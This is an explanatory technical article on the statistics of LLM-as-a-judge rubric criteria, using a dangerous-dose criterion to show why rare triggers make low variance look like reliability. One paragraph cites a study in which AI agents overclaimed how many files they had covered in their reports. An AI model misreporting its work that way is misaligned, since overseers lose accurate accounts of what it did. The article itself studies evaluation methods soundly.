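# When low variance in a judging criterion means triviality rather than reliability

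## What a judging criterion is and why low variance looks like quality

A rubric is a list of written requirements, called criteria, for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and laboratory reports, and AI developers now use them to grade language models on tasks with no single right answer, such as giving medical advice. In the simplest form, a response either meets a criterion or does not, and the criterion carries a weight in the total score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes this form alongside graded and multiple-choice ones.

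Grading by hand is slow, so the grader is usually a second language model, the judge. Autorubric, an open-source toolkit, sends the judge one criterion at a time and collects a verdict of "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a short explanation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such verdicts into a score, in one of their methods, by taking a weighted average:

score = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

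Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores as the reward in training, which makes the kinds of response that score well more frequent. A faulty criterion can therefore distort both the assessment of one model and the training of the next.

Some criteria describe what a response should contain and others describe faults. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-generated health summaries against 41,180 criteria, 12,218 of which described content to avoid. The clinical benchmark in *GAPS* (2025) has four tiers of things an answer should not contain, with overdosing in the most serious tier. Faults that serious should be rare in a competent model's output, so scores on a criterion that checks for one would vary little.

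For example, a developer collects 500 answers to ordinary health questions about colds, headaches and poor sleep, and has a judge apply the criterion "does not recommend a dangerous dose" to each answer several times. Five of the answers recommend a dangerous dose, though the developer does not know it. Those five trigger the criterion, meaning that the correct verdict for them is the rarer one, here "unmet". The trigger rate is five in 500, or 1%. The judge flags an answer when it returns "unmet", whether or not that verdict is correct.

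The 500 answers are the calibration sample, the responses on which the developer estimates how much the verdicts vary, or how far judges agree, before using the criterion elsewhere. The new setting may be quite different, such as a service for people with chronic pain where half the questions concern a dose. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses separate probability distributions for the calibration responses and the responses under evaluation, and the trigger rate can differ between them.

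Real rubrics do miss errors of this kind. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a medical answer with a safe instruction beside a copy in which the dose is a hundred times too large; the same rubric and judge gave the two indistinguishable scores. Of the 13 kinds of error planted in answers, dosage errors were among the least well detected, although the clinicians who reviewed them agreed that they could change a diagnosis or treatment. The main cause was that the rubrics often had no criterion about the fact that the error altered. The obvious remedy is to add a criterion about dangerous doses, and the developer then has to find out whether it works.

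### Two kinds of variance

A judge can give different verdicts on the same response across runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task, and on one task 56% did. On other tasks, the verdict never changed. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so these figures probably overstate how much verdicts vary on easy cases.

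Disagreement of this sort, between repeated runs or between different judges looking at one response, is within-response variance. Between-response variance is how much the average verdict differs from one response to another. For yes/no verdicts, let pᵢ be the chance that the judge flags response i. The within-response variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all responses, and the between-response variance is the variance of the pᵢ. They add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall share of flags. This total peaks at 0.25, when the judge flags half of the responses, and is only 0.0099 when it flags 1%. So when flags are rare, both variances must be small, however good or bad the judge is.

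Three hypothetical judges illustrate this. None of them ever flags a safe answer. The first flags every dangerous dose, the second flags each one with a 50% probability, and the third never flags any.

| Judge | Within-response, 5 of 500 dangerous | Between-response, 5 of 500 dangerous | Within-response, 250 of 500 dangerous | Between-response, 250 of 500 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous dose | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.25 |
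| Catches half, at random | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Catches none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the developer's sample, the coin-tossing judge looks very reliable, because two runs agree on an average of 497.5 out of 500 answers. If half the answers in the sample contained dangerous doses, agreement would fall to 75%. These figures assume that the judge is consistent on harmless answers. If it raised false alarms at random, the two runs would also disagree on some of the other 495 answers, which would show the developer that its verdicts were noisy.

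Evaluators usually want the first kind of variance to be low and the second to be high. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that splits the variance of scores by its sources. It treats the variance between responses as the signal and divides it by the sum of that signal and the error from runs, prompts and models. The blind judge has neither signal nor error, so its ratio is zero divided by zero.

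When answers receive similar scores, a normal amount of disagreement between judges can also look alarming. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six judges graded answers to Taiwanese examination questions. On questions without a published rubric, the judges' agreement coefficient, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.466, compared with 0.94 or more on the others. The judges differed from each other about as much on the questions without a rubric as on those with detailed rubrics, but the spread between answers was about a fifth of its usual size. Repeat grades were also steadiest on the questions without a rubric, and Lin's explanation is that "a judge that gives everything 0.85 is very stable."

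A reliability coefficient can depend heavily on which answers are in the sample. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in the number of checklist items they satisfied. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes/no items, moved from 0.01 to 0.68. On Zhu's real set of answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The match was this close partly by luck, because the judge's mistakes happened to cluster in a way that raised the coefficient. Still, it would be wrong to take 0.52 as a measure of the judge's quality, since it mostly reflected the make-up of the sample.

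### Why people measure spread at all

A developer can measure a judge's variance and agreement without human labels by running it five times overnight, but checking whether its verdicts are right takes someone who knows the answer. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an expert oncologist's labelling costs up to $500 an hour. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed graduate-level researchers at 7.3 minutes for an easy comparison of two answers and 10.4 minutes for a hard one. At the faster pace and the oncologist's price, 500 judgments would take about 61 hours and cost about $30,000. This estimate is crude, and a single yes/no verdict on a dose should take less time, but most rubrics have many criteria.

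Feng and colleagues also give the best argument for taking consistency seriously. They scored 13 judges only on whether their preferences stayed the same when the order of the answers changed and whether those preferences formed a coherent ranking. These scores tracked the judges' performance on two benchmarks with reference labels, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89, so consistency can be evidence of accuracy. However, every item in that test made the judge choose between answers, and the judge could make a mistake each time. With the dose criterion, the judge has that opportunity on only five answers in 500.

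### Three readings of a nearly constant verdict

Suppose the judge returns "met" on 497 of the 500 answers and gives almost the same verdicts when rerun. The criterion may be reliable, with judges reaching reproducible verdicts both on answers that trigger it and on answers that do not, in a sample that contains few answers that trigger it. It may be trivial, so that nearly every response would get the same verdict in any population where it will be used. Or it may be untested, with verdicts that hardly vary in this sample but could vary a good deal elsewhere.

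The 500 answers are consistent with all of these. Calling the criterion reliable is a claim about how the judge behaves on dangerous answers, of which the sample has five, and calling it trivial is a claim about populations that the developer has not sampled. "Untested" describes the evidence, and it stops applying once somebody runs the judge on enough dangerous answers. You also can't tell whether a criterion is trivial from its wording alone. "Does not recommend a dangerous dose" is trivial for a chatbot that tells hospital visitors where to park, but not for one that advises on painkillers.

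When nearly all the verdicts on a criterion are the same, a developer can make two opposite mistakes. One is to trust the criterion because the within-response variance is low, meaning the judges agree. The other is to delete it because the between-response variance is low, meaning it doesn't separate the responses. In both cases, the developer treats a fact about the sample as a fact about the criterion.

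A criterion that every response meets is a reasonable candidate for deletion, because it uses a judge call each time, makes the rubric look more thorough than it is, and does nothing to rank the responses at hand. Several methods therefore filter or weight criteria by variance. *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing* (2026), for example, drops any criterion whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 or less, which would include a yes/no criterion that flags one response in 500. But this reasoning holds only for the responses at hand. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which builds rubrics by comparing several attempts at one task, treats a constant verdict as a reason to re-examine a criterion rather than as proof of a defect, because every attempt may legitimately satisfy a safety constraint. It also warns that uniformly strong attempts produce constant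 verdicts almost as surely as uniformly weak ones. *EvoRubric* (2026) similarly notes that a valid criterion can become uninformative during training once all current responses satisfy it.

*Prosa*, a Brazilian benchmark (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), illustrates both mistakes. Malaquias Junior and colleagues wrote 12,920 criteria for 1,000 real conversations and removed as "trivial" any that all 16 of their candidate models passed. This was reasonable for ranking those 16 models, but it doesn't show that the criteria were trivial in general. The conversations came from a public collection that includes only non-toxic exchanges, which are unlikely to trigger a safety criterion. After this and four other filters had removed about a third of the criteria, the share of verdicts on which all three judges agreed fell from 87.6% to 83.8%. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had expected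 the drop, because the discarded "trivial" criteria were the ones on which agreement is easiest. Treating the earlier figure as a measure of the judges' skill would therefore have overstated it, since many of the verdicts required no skill.

### Reproducible verdicts and correct ones

Even when a sample contains many triggers, agreement does not prove that the verdicts are correct. Verdicts are reliable if they are reproducible and valid if they are correct. The blind judge in the table is perfectly reliable on the sample with 250 dangerous answers, but it wrongly returns "met" for all 250 every time.

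Real judges come close to this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. Two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 for self-agreement on repeated runs but strongly favoured an answer for its position, first or second, in the prompt. A judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score for repeatability. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) separately measured whether judges keep the same judgment when only the surface of a text changes, and whether they change it when the quality at issue changes. A good judge should do both, but highly stable judges scored 0.945 on the first and 0.319 on the second. Missing a change in quality is the more worrying failure for the dose criterion, because a misplaced decimal point changes very little of the text.

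Comparisons with people support the same conclusion, with some reservations. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three model judges agreed with each other on comprehensiveness far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on a scale that corrects for chance), but their scores correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average human score. Part of that weak correlation must come from the annotators' disagreement with each other, which makes their average an unreliable standard. The clinical evidence in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) bears more directly on safety. All four model judges passed more answers than the stricter of two independent clinicians did on the same 50 items.

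Rewriting a criterion until the judges agree doesn't bring them closer to people either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model edited the clauses on which judges split, without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with humans. Human labels also show the direction of the errors, which no measure of spread can. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. For a safety criterion, a lean towards acceptance is more dangerous than a lean towards rejection.

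Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten such judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, by the usual formula for correlated observations, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. If all ten overlook the same hundredfold dose, they will agree about that answer as closely as they agree about the harmless ones.

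## What probability shows about agreement and rare triggers

The three judges in the earlier table never flagged a harmless answer, but real judges sometimes do. A model that allows for false alarms has three numbers: the trigger rate, p; the sensitivity, s, which is the chance that the judge flags a dangerous answer; and the false alarm rate, f, the chance that it flags a harmless one. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) applies a more general version to people labelling word meanings. That version gives each true category its own rate and each annotator a separate accuracy for each category. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to reconcile patient histories taken by several doctors.

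### How often two verdicts disagree

Suppose that the judge gives two independent verdicts on one dangerous answer. The chance that it flags the answer the first time and not the second is s(1 − s). The opposite order is equally likely, so the two verdicts differ with probability 2s(1 − s). For a harmless answer the same reasoning gives 2f(1 − f). Weighting the two by the shares of dangerous and harmless answers gives:

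chance of disagreement = p · 2s(1 − s) + (1 − p) · 2f(1 − f)

As p approaches zero, the first term, which contains s, also approaches zero. That leaves 2f(1 − f), which measures only how consistent the judge is on harmless answers. Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, dangerous answers can add at most p/2 to the disagreement. At a trigger rate of 1%, they add at most half a percentage point, no matter how bad the judge is.

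Suppose a poor judge has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a good one has 0.98, both with a false alarm rate of 0.01. On the developer's sample, where 1% of the answers are dangerous, the poor judge agrees with itself 97.6% of the time and the good one 98.0%. With 500 answers, the standard error of each figure is about 0.7 points, so the developer can't tell the judges apart. It would take about 8,900 answers for the gap to reach twice its standard error. If half the answers were dangerous, the figures would be 75% and 97%, and 500 answers would be more than enough to tell the judges apart.

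The poor judge contradicts itself on about 12 of the 500 answers and the good judge on 10. Nearly ten of each judge's contradictions are on harmless answers. The five dangerous answers add 2.4 contradictions for the poor judge and 0.2 for the good one. About a fifth of the poor judge's disputed answers are therefore dangerous, compared with one in fifty of the good judge's, so the developer would learn more from reading the disputed answers than from counting them.

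A worse judge can also have higher self-agreement. The term s(1 − s) has the same value for a judge that catches 98% of dangerous doses and for one that misses 98%. A judge that misses all of them, with the same false alarm rate as the good judge, agrees with itself slightly more often (98.04% against 98.00%). False alarms affect self-agreement far more than misses do. If the poor judge's false alarm rate were 0.001, its self-agreement would be 99.3%, so it would look better than the good judge while still missing 40% of the dangerous doses.

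Running the judge more times on the same answers doesn't solve the problem, because it adds no dangerous answers. It can also make the evidence look stronger than it is if the developer counts every verdict as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues used the votes of ten judges on samples of 100 answer pairs to test whether one set of answers was better than another. The difference was significant in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

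### Agreement on the flags alone

Two runs can agree on most answers even if they never flag the same one. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, derive the lowest agreement possible for a given number of flags. For two runs over N answers with T flags in total, it is 1 − T/N when T ≤ N. If each run flags five of the 500 answers, with none in common, they still agree on 98%, the same figure as for the good judge.

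Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Annotators may argue about which animal it shows, but they all agree that it shows no horse, and adding more absent animals to the list raises their agreement. Agreement about absence can still be useful. An aircraft engineer working through a checklist of possible defects should leave almost every box empty, and confirming that the defects are absent is part of the job. Menzner and Leidner's test is whether the annotators considered each label and whether confirming its absence is as valuable as confirming its presence. Identical "met" verdicts on the dose criterion can't show whether the judge checked the dose.

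They recommend looking at positive and negative agreement separately. Positive agreement is the share of flags in one run that the other run repeats. Under the model above it is:

positive agreement = (p·s² + (1 − p)·f²) / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

At a trigger rate of 1%, positive agreement is 23% for the poor judge and 49% for the good one, a much clearer difference than between their overall agreement rates of 97.6% and 98.0%. But the developer would have to estimate it from only eight to ten flags per run, and it also depends on how common dangerous answers are in the sample. The good judge scores only 49% because about half its flags are false alarms, which a second run rarely repeats. If dangerous and harmless answers were equally common, its positive agreement would be 97%.

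*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports high self-agreement for a judge that read 774 runs in which an AI agent had covered only some of the files it was supposed to. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. Over eight repeats, the verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. A simple check had already removed the runs with full coverage, so those easy cases did not inflate the result. The study uses the repeats to show that its overall rates of misleading reports would hardly change if the judge ran again, and they support that conclusion. They don't show how well the judge recognizes each kind of report, because if one of the three were rare, the judge could give inconsistent verdicts on it all the time and still score nearly as high.

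### The intraclass correlation

Let q be the chance that the judge flags a particular response, and let v be a single verdict, equal to 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Two independent verdicts on that response disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average rate of disagreement is exactly twice the within-response variance. As noted earlier, this and the between-response variance add up to the total variance, a result known as the law of total variance:

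Var(v) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

E is the average over responses, Var(q) is the between-response variance, and the last term is the within-response variance. The intraclass correlation is Var(q)/Var(v), the share of the variance in single verdicts that comes from stable differences between responses.

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, show that this ratio is also the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. They assume that verdicts on a response are independent once q is fixed. Two verdicts then vary together only because q differs between responses, so their covariance is Var(q). Estimating the ratio takes at least two verdicts per response, because one verdict per response gives only the overall flag rate, m. That determines the total variance, m(1 − m), but not how it divides into its two parts.

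If the judge has one flag probability for dangerous answers and another for harmless ones, the ratio becomes:

intraclass correlation = p(1 − p)(s − f)² / (m(1 − m)), where m = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Like positive agreement, it separates the two judges better than overall agreement does, but changes with the trigger rate:

| Judge | Trigger rate | Agreement | Positive agreement | Intraclass correlation |
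|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (s = 0.6) | 0.5% | 97.8% | 15% | 0.14 |
| Poor (s = 0.6) | 1% | 97.6% | 23% | 0.22 |
| Poor (s = 0.6) | 50% | 75% | 59% | 0.41 |
| Good (s = 0.98) | 0.5% | 98.0% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Good (s = 0.98) | 1% | 98.0% | 49% | 0.48 |
| Good (s = 0.98) | 50% | 97% | 97% | 0.94 |

The good judge's correlation is 0.32 on a sample with few dangerous answers, lower than the poor judge's 0.41 on a balanced sample. A developer who compared the two figures without knowing the trigger rates would choose the wrong judge. The poor judge's correlation peaks at 0.50, when about 17% of the answers are dangerous, and declines as the sample becomes more balanced. The correlation therefore depends on the sample as well as the judge, and so does kappa, a more common correction for chance agreement.

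Yin and colleagues treat the average pass rate and the intraclass correlation as separate parameters. They conclude that their filter, which drops criteria with unreliable verdicts, doesn't penalize those that "flag rare but consistently judged failures". This holds if the judge is also consistent on harmless answers. Without false alarms, the good judge's correlation would be 0.98 even at a trigger rate of 1%. With a false alarm rate of 0.01, there are about as many false alarms as correct flags, and the correlation falls to 0.48. For a given judge, the pass rate and the correlation change together as the trigger rate changes.

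Averaging several verdicts raises the reliability coefficient. For K verdicts per response and an intraclass correlation of φ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ). With five verdicts, the poor judge's 0.22 at a 1% trigger rate becomes 0.59. But its average score for a dangerous answer is still 0.6, and a majority vote of five runs would catch 68% of the dangerous doses instead of 60%. If its sensitivity were 0.4, voting would reduce the share caught to 32%. Repetition makes the result more reproducible in both cases, but it reinforces whichever verdict the judge already gives more often.

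If every verdict is identical, the correlation is undefined, and Yin and colleagues set their simplest estimate of reliability to zero. The verdicts then score 100% for agreement and zero for reliability, though they contain no evidence about how the judge treats a dangerous answer. Yin and colleagues therefore use this estimate only as a diagnostic, and their filter keeps a criterion when there is too little evidence to judge it.

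### When verdicts are not independent

The disagreement formula treats all dangerous answers as equally easy to recognize, so two verdicts are independent once you know whether the answer is dangerous. Yin and colleagues assume only that verdicts on a given response are independent, and they allow the probability of a flag to differ between dangerous answers. This weaker assumption suits repeated runs of one judge with random sampling, because each run draws a fresh verdict from the same distribution.

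Real items vary in difficulty, as Yagubyan's repeated comparisons showed. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, the median share of verdicts that differed from the majority was 4%, but the mean was 13.3%, because fewer than half of the tasks accounted for most of these verdicts. Using a single probability for every item would hide this variation.

As an extreme case, suppose three in five dangerous doses are obvious and the judge always flags them, while the other two involve a misplaced decimal point and the judge always misses them. Its sensitivity is still 0.6. Yet two runs never disagree about a dangerous answer, and on the balanced sample the judge agrees with itself 99% of the time instead of 75%. The intraclass correlation is 0.98, higher than the good judge's 0.94. Rerunning the judge on a sample with many triggers therefore reveals random misses but never consistent ones. To find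 those, the developer needs to know which answers are dangerous.

Passonneau and Carpenter describe a similar effect among human annotators. In a collection of texts that one of them helped build, annotators marking names tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones, which increased their agreement on wrong labels. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no task and make mistakes independently, they will both be wrong on 4% of the items, and each of those counts as agreement. Passonneau and Carpenter also point out that researchers rarely check whether the subset on which they measure agreement represents the whole collection.

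Correlated errors between different judges have the same effect. If two judges have equal error rates and their errors have a correlation of ρ among dangerous answers, the chance that they disagree about one is 2s(1 − s)(1 − ρ). The term for harmless answers shrinks in the same way. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.56 for three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These judges were 91–93% accurate, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using different providers didn't lower the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges from Google alone.

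If the 0.56 correlation applied to two poor judges, their agreement on the balanced sample would rise from 75% to 89%, and the chance that both miss the same dangerous dose would rise from 16% to 29%. At a 1% trigger rate, agreement would rise from 97.6% to 98.9%. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation on comparisons between answers, so it could be quite different for overlooked doses. Any positive correlation, however, makes the judges agree more than their error rates would suggest. Independent judges are possible in principle, and the correlation between leading judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. But the small judges were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of 11 did slightly worse by majority vote than the three leading judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

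A developer can also create dependence by removing randomness from the judge, for example with greedy decoding, which makes a language model always choose the most probable next token. Yin and colleagues found that greedy decoding made verdicts more stable but lowered their agreement with human experts by more than 15% compared with a high-effort reasoning setting. Stability from greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence of quality. The high retest figures that Norman and colleagues reported need the same caution, because they ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from sampling.

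### What a count of zero allows

Suppose a pharmacist reads 300 answers and finds no dangerous dose. If the trigger rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 1%, so a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a trigger rate of about 1%. For a sample of n answers, the trigger rate that gives a 5% chance is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

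Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this "rule of three" to surgeons when some were claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the limit for 300 clean answers rises to about 1.5%.

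A rubric may have many criteria that no answer in the sample triggers. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) concerns this situation, in which separate 95% limits don't give 95% confidence in all the limits at once. A simple, cautious remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error among the criteria. With 20 criteria and 300 answers, this raises each limit from 1% to 2%.

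These limits assume a reader who recognizes every trigger. If the developer sees only the judge's verdicts, zero flags directly limit only the flag rate. With no false alarms, the flag rate is p·s, so the limit on the trigger rate is about 3/(n·s). For the poor judge and 300 answers, this is 1.7%. For a judge that never flags anything, there is no limit, because it would return 300 clean verdicts even if every answer were dangerous.

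A clean result can still be strong evidence that triggers are not common. Kaur (2026) defends safety tests on these grounds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model produces harmful output for 1% of prompts, a test with 520 independent prompts has only a 0.5% chance of finding none. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 59.4%, and if it is 0.01%, the chance is 94.9%. The developer's 300 clean answers are therefore good evidence that dangerous doses are not a frequent fault in this population, and they could justify omitting the criterion from a routine ranking of similar answers. They provide almost no evidence against a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers, which could still matter in a service with millions of users.

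Training often uses much smaller samples. Yin and colleagues sample 16 responses, called rollouts, per prompt from the model being trained and judge each one five times. At a trigger rate of 1%, 16 independent rollouts contain no trigger 85% of the time, and repeated judging doesn't change that. Sixteen rollouts without a trigger are compatible with trigger rates of up to 17%. When a criterion doesn't vary within such a group, the most likely explanation is often that nothing triggered it.

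Responses, like judges, may not be independent. Kaur notes that test prompts often come from a fairly small number of templates, so harmful responses occur in clusters. The correction is the same as for correlated judges, which is to divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ for clusters of m responses with a correlation of ρ. If the 300 answers came from 12 templates of 25 questions each, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 88 independent answers, and the limit would rise from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate, but clustering always makes a clean sample more likely at a given trigger rate. Rollouts from the same prompt also cluster, since a question about painkillers may lead to several dangerous answers and a question about parking to none.

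More data of the same kind will narrow the limit only for the population it came from. Kaur shows that without some assumption connecting the test prompts to those in deployment, a test with zero harmful responses puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment. Suppose a model gives dangerous doses only when asked about dosage, and one calibration question in 1,000 is about dosage. The trigger rate in calibration then can't exceed 0.1%, even if the model gets every dosage question wrong. In the chronic-pain service, where half the questions concern a dose, that same model would give dangerous advice in half its answers.

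## What item response theory says about criteria that rarely vary

To use a criterion on a new population, a developer would like to describe it in a way that does not depend on the sample used to calibrate it. Item response theory, a branch of educational measurement, is meant to make this possible. A question's pass rate depends on which students sat the exam, so the theory instead uses one set of parameters for the question and a separate ability parameter for each student. In work on rubrics, the criteria usually take the place of the questions, and the responses, or the systems that wrote them, take the place of the students.

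### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Under the two-parameter logistic model, the chance that a response of quality θ meets a criterion is:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The scale for θ is arbitrary, and researchers usually set the average quality to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The difficulty, b, is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises around b. When a is large, the chance rises from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of quality. When a is close to zero, good and bad responses meet the criterion at similar rates.

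Item information measures how precisely a verdict on one criterion locates a response at a given quality level. In this model it is:

I(θ) = a²P(θ)(1 − P(θ))

If verdicts on different criteria are independent once θ is fixed, their information adds up, and the standard error of the estimated quality is one divided by the square root of the total information. When nearly every response at some quality level meets a criterion, or nearly every one fails it, the variance of the yes/no verdict, P(1 − P), is close to zero, so the criterion provides almost no information at that level.

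Suppose the developer adds a demanding criterion, "adjusts the maximum dose for people with kidney disease", with a = 2 and b = 3. Only outstanding answers are likely to meet it:

| Quality of the answer | Chance of meeting the criterion | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.25% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.00 |

It would take about a hundred such criteria to measure an average answer as precisely as one of them measures an answer at quality 3. By contrast, nearly every answer meets the dangerous-dose criterion, so its b is low. With a = 2 and b = −3, its information is again 0.01 at average quality and rises to 1.0 at quality −3. If quality follows a normal distribution, about 1.4% of answers would fail it, close to the 1% in the developer's sample.

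This model assumes that one underlying quality, θ, drives all the verdicts. A misplaced decimal point can occur in an otherwise excellent answer, so the verdict on the dose can depend very little on θ, which makes the discrimination parameter a small. With a = 0.2, item information cannot exceed 0.01 at any quality level, even if the judge catches every dangerous dose. Item information measures how much a verdict contributes to the estimate of overall quality, not how well the judge detects the fault.

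### Stable parameters and unstable estimates

Item response theory is useful for this problem mainly because of a property psychometricians call invariance, which means that an item's statistics do not depend on the particular students used to calibrate it. Hambleton lists this among the theory's advantages in *Applications of Latent Trait Theory*, whose title uses an older name for the theory. The older approach, classical test theory, lacks this property. Woodson notes in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales* that the classical statistics for difficulty, discrimination, reliability and validity all depend heavily on the calibration sample.

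Invariance applies to the true parameters, and only if the model is correct. The developer still has to estimate them. If a and the quality of each answer are already known, the information that one verdict provides about b is also a²P(1 − P). Five hundred verdicts on answers of average quality would then estimate the kidney criterion's difficulty with a standard error of about 0.45, compared with 0.045 for 500 answers at quality 3. A sample of answers whose quality is far from b therefore gives an imprecise estimate of b, even though b is the same in both samples.

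In practice a is unknown too, which makes the problem worse. If all the answers are of average quality, the data determine only the product ab, because P depends on −ab when θ is 0. These criteria would be indistinguishable in such a sample:

| Discrimination and difficulty | Share meeting it at quality 0 | Share meeting it at quality 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 6, b = 1 | 0.25% | nearly 100% |
| a = 2, b = 3 | 0.25% | 50% |
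| a = 1, b = 6 | 0.25% | 4.7% |

With a pass rate of 0.25%, there is a 29% chance that none of the 500 answers meets the criterion. If none does, the fit keeps improving as b increases, so there is no finite best estimate. By the rule of three, 500 identical verdicts rule out pass rates above about 0.6%. If a is 2, b is therefore at least 2.6 on the quality scale, but it has no upper limit. A constant sample is consistent with an untested criterion, whose difficulty might be 3, just beyond the sample, and with a trivial one, whose difficulty might be 20, beyond any response the developer will ever see. Analysts can get a finite estimate by adding a prior distribution for b, but the estimate then comes mostly from the prior.

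Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, run into the same problem with rating scales. Their model has a threshold between each pair of neighbouring ratings. A judge that uses all five ratings yields four thresholds, but one that gives only 3, 4 or 5 yields two, because there are no data on the lower ratings. Choi and colleagues conclude that the fitted parameters of such judges are not comparable. A yes/no criterion has a single threshold, b, which cannot be estimated if the verdict never varies.

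There is some evidence that the parameters of real criteria carry over to new data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had language models judge search results against five yes/no criteria, ranging from whether a document is on topic to whether it covers the topic in depth. They estimated each criterion's difficulty and discrimination on all but one of 13 datasets, then used those fixed values to predict the verdicts on the remaining dataset. The prediction error (cross-entropy) was 60.6% lower than when they predicted from each criterion's pass rate in the other datasets. On a second collection, which requires more reasoning, it was 46.5% lower. Part of this gain must come from sources other than the criterion parameters, because the model also used a separate ranking of the documents and fitted two numbers for each query on the new data.

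On a third collection, TREC-DL, the criteria changed their order of difficulty. The criterion that a document discusses the specific entity in the query was harder to meet than the one about useful information in the first two collections, but easier in TREC-DL. One of the judges, GPT-OSS-120B, graded all three collections, so a change of judge doesn't explain the reversal. The order changed even though these criteria had plenty of positive and negative verdicts in the calibration data. There is much less reason to expect an estimate to transfer for a criterion that almost never triggers.

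### The dispute over variance in mastery tests

Psychometricians have argued about items with no variance in mastery tests, which compare each student with a fixed standard, such as being able to add fractions, instead of ranking students against each other. Popham and Husek (1969) held that a good item in such a test may show no variance, because every student answers correctly if the teaching has worked. Deleting the item for its lack of variance would remove from the test something the students were supposed to learn.

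In *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1974), Woodson called this position an error because it evaluates items by their statistics in a sample. Woodson argued that an item may have no variance in a particular sample but must have some in the population for which the test was designed. An item that never varies in that population gives no information. Millman and Popham replied later that year.

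Woodson's distinction corresponds closely to the one between untested and trivial criteria, and it makes the choice of intended population important. For the dose criterion, that population has to include the dangerous answers the developer wants to rule out, whether or not the current model produces any. If it included only a well-behaved model's answers, the criterion would become worthless as soon as the model was safe.

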